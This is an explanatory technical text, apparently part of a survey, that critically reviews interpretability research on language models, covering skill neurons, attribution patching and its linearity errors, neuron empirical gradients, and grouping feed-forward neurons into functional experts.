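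### Adding noise to the top neurons

To test whether the model needs its skill neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the activations of a growing share of neurons, starting with the most predictive. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much further than when they chose the neurons at random.

This is evidence that the model depends on the top neurons as a group. It is weak evidence about any single neuron, since each curve shows the effect of disturbing many at once. The comparison with random neurons is also imperfect, because the same noise does more damage on any task when a neuron has large output weights. If predictive neurons tend to have larger output weights than average, part of the extra loss is unrelated to the task.

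Results across tasks partly answer this objection. When Wang and colleagues disturbed neurons in the order of their predictivity for SST-2 or IMDB, accuracy on TweetEval fell much more than when they used the orders for inference or topic tasks. General differences between predictive neurons and the rest can't easily explain this, because all of these orders start with neurons that are predictive for some task. Subject matter can't explain it either, because SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews and TweetEval doesn't. The most obvious similarity between the three datasets is that they all involve sentiment.

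### How specific the neurons are

Wang and colleagues made the same comparison for every pair of tasks. They defined the importance of task S's neurons to task T as the area between two curves of accuracy on T, one from disturbing neurons in random order and the other from disturbing them in the order for S. Importance was clearly higher when S and T were of the same type.

They report these areas as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for each task T. This shows which neurons matter more but hides how much the others matter. Areas of 10, 5 and 0 have the same z-scores as areas of 10, 9.8 and 9.6, even though in the second case neurons from all three tasks do almost equal damage. The results therefore support relative specialization but can't establish that a task needs only its own neurons.

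A separate test compared the tasks' neuron rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tasks rank the neurons identically and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Correlations were clearly higher between tasks of the same type, and the rankings became more task-specific from the bottom layer to the top.

These correlations cover every neuron in a layer, so two tasks could have similar rankings overall but different neurons in the top 1%. The correlations also don't reflect direction. If a neuron is more active on favourable reviews and less active on entailment, step 3 gives it a high score for both tasks.

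The top neurons seem to carry more information about a task than the rest. A soft prompt trained for one task sometimes works on another, and earlier work had tried to predict when by measuring how many activated neurons the two prompts share. The correlation between this overlap and actual transfer was 0.53 with all neurons included, and 0.71 when Wang and colleagues counted only the target task's top 20%.

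### Skills or words

A neuron could predict sentiment just by responding to words like "awful". To check, Wang and colleagues listed the words whose vectors were most and least similar to the top neuron's input weights, and the words for which its average activation was highest and lowest. They found that the words for SST-2 conveyed no sentiment and that those for the other tasks generally gave no clues to the answer.

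Their word lists don't entirely support this. The ten words least similar to the SST-2 neuron's weights include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", all of which could appear in a bad review. The words with the lowest average activation include "repression", "illegal" and "abusers". The most similar words are mostly fragments such as "ITIES". The neuron seems to have some relation to unfavourable words, at least at the low end of these rankings. This doesn't show that individual words explain its 91.6% accuracy, but the check is too informal to rule out that they contribute.

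The result for MNLI is odder, because the words with the lowest average activation for one of its top neurons include "screwed", "ruin" and "spite", which have no obvious connection with whether one sentence follows from another. The model used the same label words for MNLI as for the sentiment tasks, "Negative", "Neutral" and "Positive", so the neuron may partly reflect the meaning of those words.

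Wang and colleagues tested the influence of label words by training prompts with random words as labels. The neuron rankings from five such words had an average correlation of 0.87 across the tasks. Most of the ranking therefore doesn't depend on the label word, but a correlation over thousands of neurons can be high even if the few at the top change.

### Whether pretraining created the skill neurons

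A skill neuron's weights come from pretraining, but the neuron may not have separated the labels before prompt training. The trained prompt might combine information in a new way and send the result through a neuron that had no particular connection with the task.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search without training any prompts. They used random vectors as prompts, ordinary written prompts, and random prompts in a model with random weights. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the top neuron or pair in each case.

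| Task | Trained prompts | Random prompts | Written prompts | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 52.8 |
| IMDB | 92.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 58.0 |
| TweetEval | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| MNLI | 74.7 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 32.2 |
| QNLI | 86.0 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 54.3 |
| AG News | 98.9 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 62.7 |
| DBpedia | 99.8 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 60.9 |

The evidence that pretraining produces skill neurons is strongest for topics. With random prompts, one neuron separates business from sport with 96.0% accuracy, and training the prompts adds only three points. For film reviews, accuracy with random prompts is 77% to 78%, far above the untrained model but well below the trained prompts. Pretraining evidently produced neurons that respond to sentiment, and training the prompts makes these neurons, or others, considerably more predictive.

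On MNLI, the pair reaches only 39.8% with random prompts, against 33.3% for guessing, so most of its accuracy above chance comes from training the prompts. Pretraining may have given the model the ability to compare two sentences, but in this test no neuron shows it clearly without a suitable prompt.

TweetEval provides no support. The untrained model's neurons score 48.3%, slightly above the pretrained model's 48.2% with random prompts. The 48.3% score was the same in all five trials and matches the share of neutral tweets in the test set, so the classifier almost certainly labeled every tweet neutral. Wang and colleagues list random guessing at 33.3% for this task, which makes all three results look better than they are.

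They also tested whether the neurons matter when the model learns the task in another way. Adapter tuning inserts small trainable layers into the frozen model. BitFit trains only the biases, which can shift a neuron's activation threshold but not its input or output weights. In models trained by either method, adding noise to the neurons found with soft prompts again reduced performance much more than adding noise to random neurons, and neurons from tasks of the same type again mattered more.

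The skill neurons are unlikely to be just a product of soft prompts, since three very different methods rely on them. But all three methods train on the task's labelled examples, so the test doesn't show that the neurons had the same role before that training. Fine-tuning all the weights might also lead the model to use different neurons, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

### Keeping only the top 2%

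In their pruning experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the top 2% of neurons active in the upper nine layers and fixed the rest at their baselines. If the 2% is spread evenly over the layers, about 550 of 27,648 neurons still respond to the input. The pruned model has 66.6% of the original parameters and runs 1.32 to 1.38 times as fast on a single processor. They then trained new soft prompts on the pruned model. The figures are accuracies in percent.

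| Task | Full model | Pruned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 89.3 | −2.5 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 87.6 | −4.0 |
| TweetEval | 70.0 | 69.0 | −1.0 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 70.0 | −6.8 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 81.0 | −4.7 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 99.8 | +1.0 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.0 | −0.7 |

On TweetEval, the two best neurons reached only 56.0%, while the 2% of neurons together supported 69.0%. This suggests that information about a tweet's sentiment is spread over many neurons, or that the model combines them in ways a simple classifier on two activations can't.

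The experiment tests whether the kept neurons are sufficient for the task. Testing whether removing them deletes the skill would require removing the top 2% and keeping the other 98%. The model might still do well without those neurons if others carry the same information.

The skill neurons can be called sufficient only in combination with the unpruned parts of the model, which include all of the attention layers and the first three feed-forward layers. Some of the pruned model's accuracy may also come from its new soft prompts, which can be trained to compensate for the missing neurons. Wang and colleagues compare the pruned model only with the full one. Keeping a random 2% of neurons instead, and training new prompts in the same way, would show how much of the accuracy depends on choosing skill neurons.

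### From labels to other measures

All of these experiments used one model, English text and classification tasks. *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (2023) repeated the search on RoBERTa and also found skill neurons in T5. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues adapted the method to the 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, a text-generating model. Each token in Qwen can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so they placed the soft prompt after the input.

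Their version replaces the task's labels with any number that one can assign to each example. They rank neurons by the absolute value of the correlation between this number and each neuron's activation. This lets them look for neurons related to something other than the answer the prompt was trained to produce.

In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote questions and answers that called for either spatial reasoning or a metaphor, and the top neuron's activations differed clearly between the two. This difference may reflect the wording more than the skill, since questions about space are full of words like "left" and "box". Another experiment used HANS, a dataset designed to detect shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence must be true because all its words appear in another sentence. The top ten neurons for identifying examples of this shortcut had correlations of at least 0.43, though at 0.43 a neuron's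 activation accounts for only about 18% of the variation.

In an experiment that needed no labels, Zhao and colleagues selected a neuron by correlating activations with the model's loss on multiple-choice arithmetic problems, then read the ten problems on which it was least active. All ten were multiplications in which the last digit alone gave away the answer. For example, 40 × 73 must end in 0, so someone choosing between 2,915, 2,920 and 2,927 doesn't have to multiply. When the researchers plotted problems with and without this shortcut separately, the neuron's activations differed clearly between the two groups.

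The neuron therefore helped Zhao and colleagues find a pattern that nobody had labelled in advance. They describe their findings as correlational, so the findings don't establish whether Qwen uses the shortcut or needs this neuron to do so. They leave the question of cause to later work.

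## Scoring neurons by their effect on the output

Predictivity depends only on a neuron's activation, not on what later layers do with it, so measuring predictivity more carefully can't show whether the model uses the neuron. The alternative is to score each neuron by how much the model's output changes when the neuron's activation changes.

### Encoded and used information

Antverg and Belinkov describe two pitfalls in ranking units by how well they predict something. One is that researchers usually judge a ranking by training a classifier on its top units, so a good score may be due to the classifier rather than the ranking.

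They compared three rankings of a model's 768 coordinates, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. One ranking uses the weights of a linear classifier. Another repeatedly adds the coordinate that most improves a classifier that assumes bell-shaped distributions. The third needs no classifier and ranks coordinates by the difference in their average values. For two labels z and z′, it is

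rᵢ = |qᵢ(z′) − qᵢ(z)|

where qᵢ(z) is the average of coordinate i over words with label z.

In almost half of the combinations, every ranking's top coordinates gave better predictions than random ones, and random ones gave better predictions than its bottom ones. In the rest, one classifier did better with random or bottom-ranked coordinates than the other did with its best ones. The bell-curve classifier was also more prone to memorizing individual words, since it learned labels that the researchers had assigned to words at random.

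This pitfall hardly affects the binary tasks of Wang and colleagues, since a fixed threshold on one activation can memorize very little. The second pitfall, that a unit can encode information the model never uses, does affect them.

To test for use, Antverg and Belinkov first set coordinates to zero. In most combinations they could zero about 400 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. They got much larger effects by shifting the coordinates towards the other label:

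hᵢ → hᵢ + αᵢ(qᵢ(z′) − qᵢ(z))

Here αᵢ is 8 for the top-ranked coordinate and falls to zero for the lowest-ranked. For English tense in the last layer, shifting 30 coordinates from the ranking by averages changed the tense of 46% of words without changing the word itself. The linear ranking needed 60 coordinates to reach 51%, and the bell-curve ranking needed 120 to reach 41%.

The ranking by averages has an advantage in this test. It selects the coordinates whose averages differ most, and the test shifts each coordinate in proportion to that difference, so the total shift is larger for a given number of coordinates. A shift of up to eight times the average difference may also take coordinates well outside their usual values. The experiment is good evidence that predicting the output differs from affecting it, but weaker evidence about which coordinates the model ordinarily uses.

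The noise tests of Wang and colleagues partly address the second pitfall, but only for predictive neurons as a group. A wrong label also doesn't show what caused the error. Antverg and Belinkov could distinguish a word in the wrong tense from a different word altogether, but a misclassified review looks the same whether the noise disrupted the model's processing of sentiment or of the whole sentence.

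### Attribution patching step by step

The most direct way to score a single neuron is activation patching, the form of ablation that replaces the neuron's value with its value from another input, and to measure how the output changes. This requires a separate run for each neuron, or 36,864 runs per pair of inputs in RoBERTa-base. Attribution patching estimates all of these changes at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients.

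1. Choose two inputs that differ in one relevant point and have different correct answers. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, who use the method to compare 46 tasks, pair an addition such as 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. For grammar, one could pair "The key", which "is" should follow, with "The keys", which "are" should follow.

2. Run the model on both inputs and record each neuron's activation, aᵢ on the original and aᵢ′ on the alternative.

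3. Define a score M for the answer. A common choice is the logit of the original's answer minus the logit of the alternative's, where a logit is the number the model gives a token before converting these numbers to probabilities. The backward pass then gives the gradient ∂M/∂aᵢ for every neuron, which is the rate at which M rises as aᵢ rises.

4. Multiply the difference in activation by the gradient:

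   estimated effect = (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) · ∂M/∂aᵢ

5. Add up the products over all pairs. If the inputs have several tokens, each neuron has a product for each token, and these are added too.

Suppose M is 3.0 on "The key", and three invented neurons have these values:

| Neuron | Activation on "The key" | Activation on "The keys" | Difference | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
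| E | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| F | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Neuron D distinguishes singular from plural, so it could have high predictivity, but nothing in the later layers responds to it. Setting neuron E to zero would lower M by roughly 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, but E is equally active on both inputs, so it can't explain why the model answers them differently. Only neuron F has an activation that both differs between the inputs and affects the answer, and patching it should lower M from 3.0 to about 2.4.

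A second pair has "The dogs" as the original and "The dog" as the alternative. F's activation goes from 0.5 to 1.5, a difference of +1.0. M is now the logit of "are" minus that of "is", so the gradient becomes −0.6. The product is −0.6 again, and the total for the two pairs is −1.2. If a neuron helped on one pair and hurt on another, its products would cancel out unless the experimenter added up their absolute values.

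The pairing removes much of the influence of subject matter. A neuron that responds only to the word "The" has the same activation on both inputs and scores zero. But the pairing also gives neurons like E a low score, so a low score doesn't mean that the model can do the task without the neuron. Han and colleagues also tested their top neurons by ablation, since a high score is only an estimate.

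### Where the linear estimate fails

The gradient is the slope of M at the neuron's current activation, and attribution patching assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to the new value. If δ is the difference in activation, the true effect is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = δM′(a) + ½δ²M″(a) + smaller terms

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. For neuron F, that term is −0.6. If the second derivative M″ were 0.4, the next term would be +0.2 and the effect would be about −0.4, so attribution patching would overstate the size of the effect by about 50%.

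In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These components are mostly attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In the naming task, the model must complete a sentence with the right name, and the alternative input has a different name. In the other two tasks, a random token replaces one of the input's tokens.

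| Model | Naming | Factual recall | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1 | – | 44.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 68.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 41.6 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 51.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 53.2 | 19.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | 60.8 | – |

Errors above 40% on every factual test are too large to dismiss, though random tokens are a severe test. A carefully matched pair usually changes less about the input, and the naming task, which is closest to using such pairs, has errors of 15% to 22%.

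For choosing neurons, the order of the scores matters more than their size. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attribution patching's estimates and the exact effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. Ignoring ties, attribution patching therefore puts two randomly chosen heads in the right order 68% to 86% of the time. Exact patching ranked one GPT-2 head 7th, while attribution patching ranked it 27th.

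Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. They found that the output's curvature with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own function f, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Adding the second term of the formula, which takes one more backward pass, cut the error for Llama-3.1-8B on naming from 19.8% to 8.4%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps cut it to 3.5%. For Pythia-410M on naming, however, adding the second term in a single step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, and using five steps reduced it only to 18.0%.

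Feed-forward neurons may be easier to score than these figures suggest. The correction removed 56% to 67% of the error when Zhang and Wang patched the input to a neuron's function f, but only 2% to 7% when they patched its output, which is the activation as defined here. They attribute the smaller improvement to the effect being nearly linear by that stage, but the remaining error could also be of a kind the correction can't remove.

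They also propose dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first as a warning sign of an inaccurate estimate. For neuron F, this ratio is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than 50%, but only 36% of the components it flagged were that far off. The ratio is therefore more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly than for deciding which to discard.

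Some errors hide important components entirely, and *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of these false negatives. The first is saturated attention. When nearly all of a token's attention goes to one other token, a small change in activation hardly shifts that attention, so the gradient is close to zero even if a larger change would redirect it. For the parts of attention that determine where it goes, the paper's fix is to recalculate the attention exactly and use gradients only from there on. The second cause is that large positive and negative effects along different paths cancel out. Randomly dropping some paths during the backward pass makes exact cancellation less likely.

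The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) compares methods for locating a behaviour inside a model. It includes measures of whether a selected circuit (a set of components and the connections between them) is faithful to the model's behaviour. Zhang and Wang report that their correction improves these measures, so the errors of plain attribution patching evidently affect faithfulness too. But a method designed for faithfulness may score individual components poorly. Zhang and Wang tested one such method, GIM, which estimated the effects of individual heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

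### The neuron empirical gradient

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested whether feed-forward neurons have linear effects. They gave seven models factual prompts, such as a request for the capital of Japan, and shifted one neuron's activation by amounts between −10 and 10. At each step they recorded the probability of the correct answer. They call a neuron linear if the shift and the change in probability have a correlation of at least 0.95, positive or negative, for shifts of up to 2.

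By this definition, 92% to 97% of randomly chosen neurons were linear in six of the models, and 65% were in Qwen2.5-7B. Random neurons mostly have tiny effects, which might look linear for that reason alone, so the researchers also tested the 100 neurons with the steepest gradients on each prompt in four models. Of these, 88% to 96% were linear. This supports the view that attribution patching works better for activations than for the components with the largest errors in Zhang and Wang's table.

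The neuron empirical gradient is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through these measurements. A slope of 0.03 means that raising the activation by 1 raises the probability of the answer by about three percentage points. Slopes were positive about as often as negative, so a search only for neurons that promote the right answer would miss about half of the neurons that affect it.

Measuring one slope takes 100 runs of the model. To avoid this, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga estimate it by taking the ordinary gradient and reversing its sign if the activation is negative. The correlation between the estimated and measured slopes was almost perfect for the BERT models, 0.81 for Llama2-7B and 0.59 for Qwen. For Llama2-7B, the estimates took 0.16 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for an established method that averages gradients over many steps.

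The sign reversal is puzzling because the slope for a small shift should equal the gradient, including its sign, as the researchers' own explanation of linearity implies. Yet in BERT-base, the unadjusted gradient had a correlation of −0.89 with the measured slope. The experiment may have moved activations away from zero instead of always increasing them, which would reverse the sign for negative activations.

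A steep gradient alone isn't evidence of a skill. In the earlier example, neuron E has the steepest gradient but doesn't distinguish singular from plural. The researchers therefore looked for neurons whose gradients indicate the right answer on many different questions.

For this they built MCEval8K, a set of 22 multiple-choice tasks with at most 8,000 questions each, covering grammar, classification, inference, facts, self-reflection (such as detecting hallucinations) and several languages. They estimate a neuron's gradient for every option in a question. If the gradients for options A to D are 0.02, −0.01, 0.05 and 0.00, the neuron predicts C, which has the highest gradient. For some neurons, the option with the lowest gradient was right more often in training, so those neurons predict that option instead. The method ranks neurons by how consistently they predict the right answer, then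 takes a majority vote of the best ones.

The table compares the accuracy (%) of the model's own answers with that of two classifiers. One classifier uses activations, as Wang and colleagues did, and the other uses gradients.

| Task | Llama2-7B: own answer | Activations | Gradients | Llama3.1-8B: own answer | Activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 36.1 | 45.3 | 49.8 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
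| News topics | 58.8 | 84.9 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 88.3 | 81.2 |
| Paraphrases | 52.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| Commonsense questions | 61.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 67.4 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Hallucination detection | 52.0 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 80.7 | 79.8 |
| Facts in five languages | 60.8 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 | 78.5 |

Both classifiers beat the model's own answers on every task, though they have the advantage of training on labelled examples. The researchers conclude that gradients are better for tasks that rely on knowledge, such as the commonsense and factual questions. But the margins there are 0.4 to 2.6 points, and a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Activations also did slightly better than gradients on both tasks in Qwen2.5-7B. The clearest difference is on news topics, where activations were better by 7 to 15 points in all four models tested with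 both methods.

Skill neurons found from gradients were easy to replace. When the researchers divided Llama2-7B's 352,256 neurons into groups of 64 by rank, accuracy fell only gradually from the best groups to the worst, and even the worst groups did better than random guessing.

This may partly follow from using probabilities. If pⱼ is the probability of option j, then

∂pⱼ/∂aᵢ = pⱼ(sᵢⱼ − s̄ᵢ)

where sᵢⱼ is the neuron's effect on the option's logit and s̄ᵢ is its average effect over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Every neuron's gradient for option j contains the same factor pⱼ. An option that the model already prefers will therefore tend to have large positive or negative gradients in every neuron, including neurons with no particular connection to the task. Using logits instead would remove this factor.

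The gradient classifier also still tests prediction. Each gradient estimates a neuron's effect on one question, but a high rank means that the pattern of gradients can be used to predict the right answer, as a pattern of activations can. The researchers do not try to change a skill by adjusting the neurons they found, and leave that to later work.

### Open-ended text and shortcuts

The correlation method that Zhao and colleagues applied to Qwen 1.5 in *Auxiliary Metrics* does not require fixed answer options. They train a soft prompt of 20 vectors to make the whole reply more probable, whatever its length. If the number they correlate with the activations is 0 for one label and 1 for the other, they are looking for the same kind of neuron as Wang and colleagues did.

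For shortcuts in language inference, one neuron was selected for distinguishing examples that invited the shortcut based on shared words from those that did not. Its activations also differed between the other types of shortcut in the dataset, so it carries more information than the distinction used to select it. Few neurons had high correlations, which suggests that such information is concentrated in a small part of the model.

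These scores are only correlations, even when they use the model's loss. Attribution patching could test whether the model uses the neuron for the last-digit shortcut in multiplication. The test would keep the same problem and right answer but change the wrong options so that they end in the same digit as the right answer. If the model relies on this neuron for the shortcut, swapping its activation between the two versions should change how strongly the model prefers the right answer.

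### Whether the methods select the same neurons

Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 of 768 coordinates from each of their three rankings. Two random sets of 100 would share 13 coordinates on average, and three would share 1.7. In all 156 combinations, the three rankings shared more coordinates than the 1.7 expected by chance. The linear ranking and the ranking by averages usually agreed most, which makes sense because both favour coordinates that separate the labels.

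The choice of ranking can still change the conclusion. With the ranking by averages, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 coordinates for grammatical number. The bell-curve ranking rarely produced so much overlap between languages. A researcher using only the bell-curve ranking could conclude that each language has its own coordinates for number, whereas the ranking by averages would suggest that languages share most of them.

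All three rankings measure prediction, so their agreement provides little evidence about whether predictive neurons also have the largest effects. The comparison of activations and gradients on MCEval8K doesn't settle this either, because it compares accuracies and not the neurons each method selects. Many groups of 64 neurons can do a task fairly well, so two methods could reach the same accuracy with no neurons in common.

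Of the three invented neurons, predictivity favours D and F, the gradient alone favours E, and attribution patching selects only F. Attribution patching gives a neuron a high score only if its activation differs between inputs with different answers, so many of the neurons it selects should also be predictive. The reverse need not hold, because a predictive neuron may have no effect on the output. One could check this overlap in RoBERTa by applying both methods to the same task at the same soft-prompt positions. The top 1% from each would contain about 369 neurons, and about four would appear in both by chance.

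## Grouping neurons into modules

Scoring neurons one at a time can miss a skill that is spread over many of them. Researchers can instead divide a layer's neurons into groups and ask whether each group serves a function. In mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the neurons are already grouped into experts, and a small network called a router chooses one or a few experts for each token. Dense models have no experts, so researchers have to find the groups themselves.

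### Splitting a finished layer into experts

In *MoEfication*, Zhang and colleagues turned dense models into mixtures of experts without changing their weights. A layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so the order of the neurons doesn't affect it, and the researchers could rearrange them and split the layer into equal groups. With 32 neurons per expert, each layer of T5-Large became 128 experts.

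They wanted neurons that are often active together to share an expert, and they compared two ways of achieving this. One applies k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the neurons' input weights, on the assumption that neurons with similar weights respond to similar tokens. The other measures joint activity directly. For each pair of neurons i and j, it computes

c(i, j) = Σₓ aᵢ(x)·aⱼ(x)

over a set of training inputs x. ReLU activations are never negative, so an input adds to the score only if both neurons are active on it. Suppose three neurons have activations of (2, 0, 1), (1, 0, 3) and (0, 4, 0) on three tokens. The first two neurons have a score of 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, and each has a score of 0 with the third, so the first two belong together. An algorithm for dividing up networks then splits the layer in such a way that high-scoring pairs mostly stay together.

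An ideal router would pick the experts with the largest total activation on each token. Finding these totals exactly requires computing every neuron, which the method is supposed to avoid. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small network for each layer to predict the totals from the token's vector. The model runs only the experts with the highest predicted totals.

In T5 models fine-tuned on three tasks, 10% to 30% of the neurons were enough to keep over 95% of the original performance. T5-XLarge, with 3 billion parameters, kept nearly 98% of its performance on film reviews and inference with 10% of its neurons, while T5-Small needed 30% to 40% for the same result. The table gives T5-Large's accuracy (%) when it uses 20% of its neurons on each token.

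| Grouping | Router | Film reviews (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Reading comprehension (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all neurons) | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Random | Trained | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Similar input weights | Ideal | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Similar input weights | Trained | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Active together | Ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
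| Active together | Trained | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretrained transformers learn functional partitions. This conclusion is weakened by the fact that an ideal router loses at most 2.2 points even when the groups are random. The loss is small mostly because activations are sparse. On film reviews, about 2.5% of T5-Large's neurons were active on an average input, or roughly 100 of the 4,096 in a layer. A random group of 32 contains 0.8 of these on average, but some groups contain two or three by chance, and the fullest fifth would contain about 56% of all active neurons. The ideal router also favours groups with large activations, so it captures an even larger share of the layer's total activation.

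Better evidence for the groups comes from a deliberately crude router, which represents each expert by the input weights of one randomly chosen neuron. With random groups, accuracy fell to 65.9% on film reviews and was 36.3% on inference, close to the 33% expected from guessing. With groups of neurons that are active together, accuracy with the same router was 85.3% on film reviews and 68.5% on inference. One neuron's input weights therefore predict fairly well when the rest of its group will be active. The neurons in a group respond to similar tokens, but they could do so without sharing a skill.

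The router also chose some experts far more often than others. In T5-Small, it chose some for more than 80% of the inputs from film reviews and others for less than 10%. The inputs sent to the least-used experts resembled one another, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these experts may serve particular topics or tasks.

### Testing whether an expert has a function

*Emergent Modularity*, by Zhang and an overlapping group of colleagues, tested this suggestion by locating the most predictive neurons in two models. One was T5, split into experts by MoEfication. The other was Switch Transformer, a similar model trained from the start with experts in every second layer, where each token goes to only one expert. Both models had 16 experts per layer in this test.

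The team built 576 classification problems with two labels each, which they call sub-functions:

- 529 are semantic. Each asks which of two meanings a word has in a sentence, such as a river bank or a bank that lends money.
- 39 concern knowledge. Each asks whether statements about one kind of relation, such as a country and its capital, are true.
- 8 are tasks, from seven datasets that include film reviews, paraphrases and grammatical acceptability. MNLI counts twice because it has three labels.

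They measured predictivity by average precision, which needs no threshold. For each neuron, they ranked the texts by its highest activation on any token. Suppose three of six texts have the positive label and rank first, second and fourth. The share of positive texts up to each of these ranks is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the average precision is their mean, 0.92. They also calculated average precision for the reverse ranking and kept the higher score. They neither trained soft prompts nor fine-tuned the models, so the scores reflect what pretraining alone produced.

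For each sub-function, they selected the top 1% of neurons in each layer. They then counted how many of these top places each expert held, adding up all the sub-functions of one type. If an expert has n neurons and holds r places, its modularization degree is

degree = (r / n) / (M·k / N)

where M is the number of sub-functions, k is the number of top neurons for each and N is the number of neurons in the layer. A degree of 1 means that the expert holds exactly its share.

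In a hypothetical layer, 1,600 neurons are divided into 16 experts of 100. Selecting the top 16 neurons for each of eight tasks gives 128 places, an average of 8 per expert. An expert with 24 places has a degree of (24/100) / (128/1,600) = 0.24/0.08 = 3. An expert counts as functional if the probability of it holding so many places by chance is below 0.001. The threshold here is about 19 places, so an expert with 24 easily qualifies.

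That probability is correct only if the top neurons for different tasks are unrelated. If the same 16 neurons were the best for all eight tasks, an expert containing three of them would hold 24 of the top places. About 7% of random groups would contain at least three of these neurons and so count as functional. The results therefore need to be compared with random groupings of the same pretrained neurons, which the team also tested. The table gives the percentage of functional experts, with the modularization degree in brackets.

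| Model and grouping | Semantic | Knowledge | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5, random groups | 1.6 (0.26) | 0.1 (0.03) | 0.1 (0.02) |
| Pretrained T5, random groups | 25.2 (1.20) | 6.1 (1.03) | 0.7 (0.22) |
| Pretrained T5, MoEfication | 33.8 (2.00) | 21.4 (2.69) | 12.0 (3.28) |
| Untrained Switch, random groups | 0.2 (0.04) | 0.1 (0.02) | 0.1 (0.02) |
| Pretrained Switch, random groups | 22.6 (1.04) | 5.2 (0.65) | 0.3 (0.07) |
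| Pretrained Switch, own experts | 35.4 (1.49) | 26.0 (1.56) | 21.9 (1.60) |

The evidence is strongest for tasks. In T5, 12.0% of experts are functional for tasks, or about two of the 16 in a layer, compared with 0.7% of random groups. For word meanings, most of the effect also appears in random groups, 25.2% of which count as functional. The degrees for random groups are harder to interpret because the team counted the degree as zero when a grouping had no functional experts, which is why many of these degrees are below 1.

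A second version of the test treats each sub-function separately to avoid the problem of shared neurons. Random groups then pass 0.1% of the time, as expected with a cutoff of 0.001. For an average task, 3.9% of T5's experts and 12.4% of Switch Transformer's pass, and the figures for word meanings and facts are similar. The concentration therefore exceeds chance for all three types, although 3.9% is less than one expert per layer.

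On average, at least 74% of the neurons in a functional expert aren't in the top 1% for any of the eight tasks. Together, the top 1% for each task make up at most 8% of a layer's neurons, and a degree of 3.28 raises that limit to 26% in a functional expert.

For T5, the method is also partly circular, because MoEfication groups neurons that respond to similar tokens, and such neurons will tend to predict the same labels. Applying MoEfication to an untrained T5 would show how much concentration this grouping produces by itself, but the untrained models in the table have only random groups. Switch Transformer doesn't have this problem, because its experts were defined before training.

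### What happens without the functional experts

To test whether T5 needs its functional experts, Zhang and colleagues split each layer into 96 smaller experts and ranked them by total predictivity for four datasets. They then added random noise to the activations of the highest-ranked experts in the last four layers, where neurons predict tasks best. Adding noise to 10% of the experts in these layers, or about 3% of all experts in the model, reduced average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of random guessing.

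Accuracy also fell on five datasets that were not used to rank the experts, including reading comprehension and yes-or-no questions. These experts evidently matter for language tasks in general. This supports the claim that they are necessary, but counts against the claim that they are specific to the four datasets used to find them. The experiment didn't measure how the noise affected word meanings or facts, so it is also unclear whether the experts matter only for tasks.

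When more than 6% of neurons were disturbed, adding noise to whole experts did more damage than adding it to the same number of individually selected neurons, even though the individually selected neurons had higher predictivity. Zhang and colleagues infer that the neurons in an expert cooperate, but redundancy could also explain the result. If similar neurons can replace one another, disturbing the best individual neurons leaves many substitutes intact, while disturbing a whole expert leaves none. A comparison with randomly chosen experts would also help, because noise in any whole expert may be unusually harmful.

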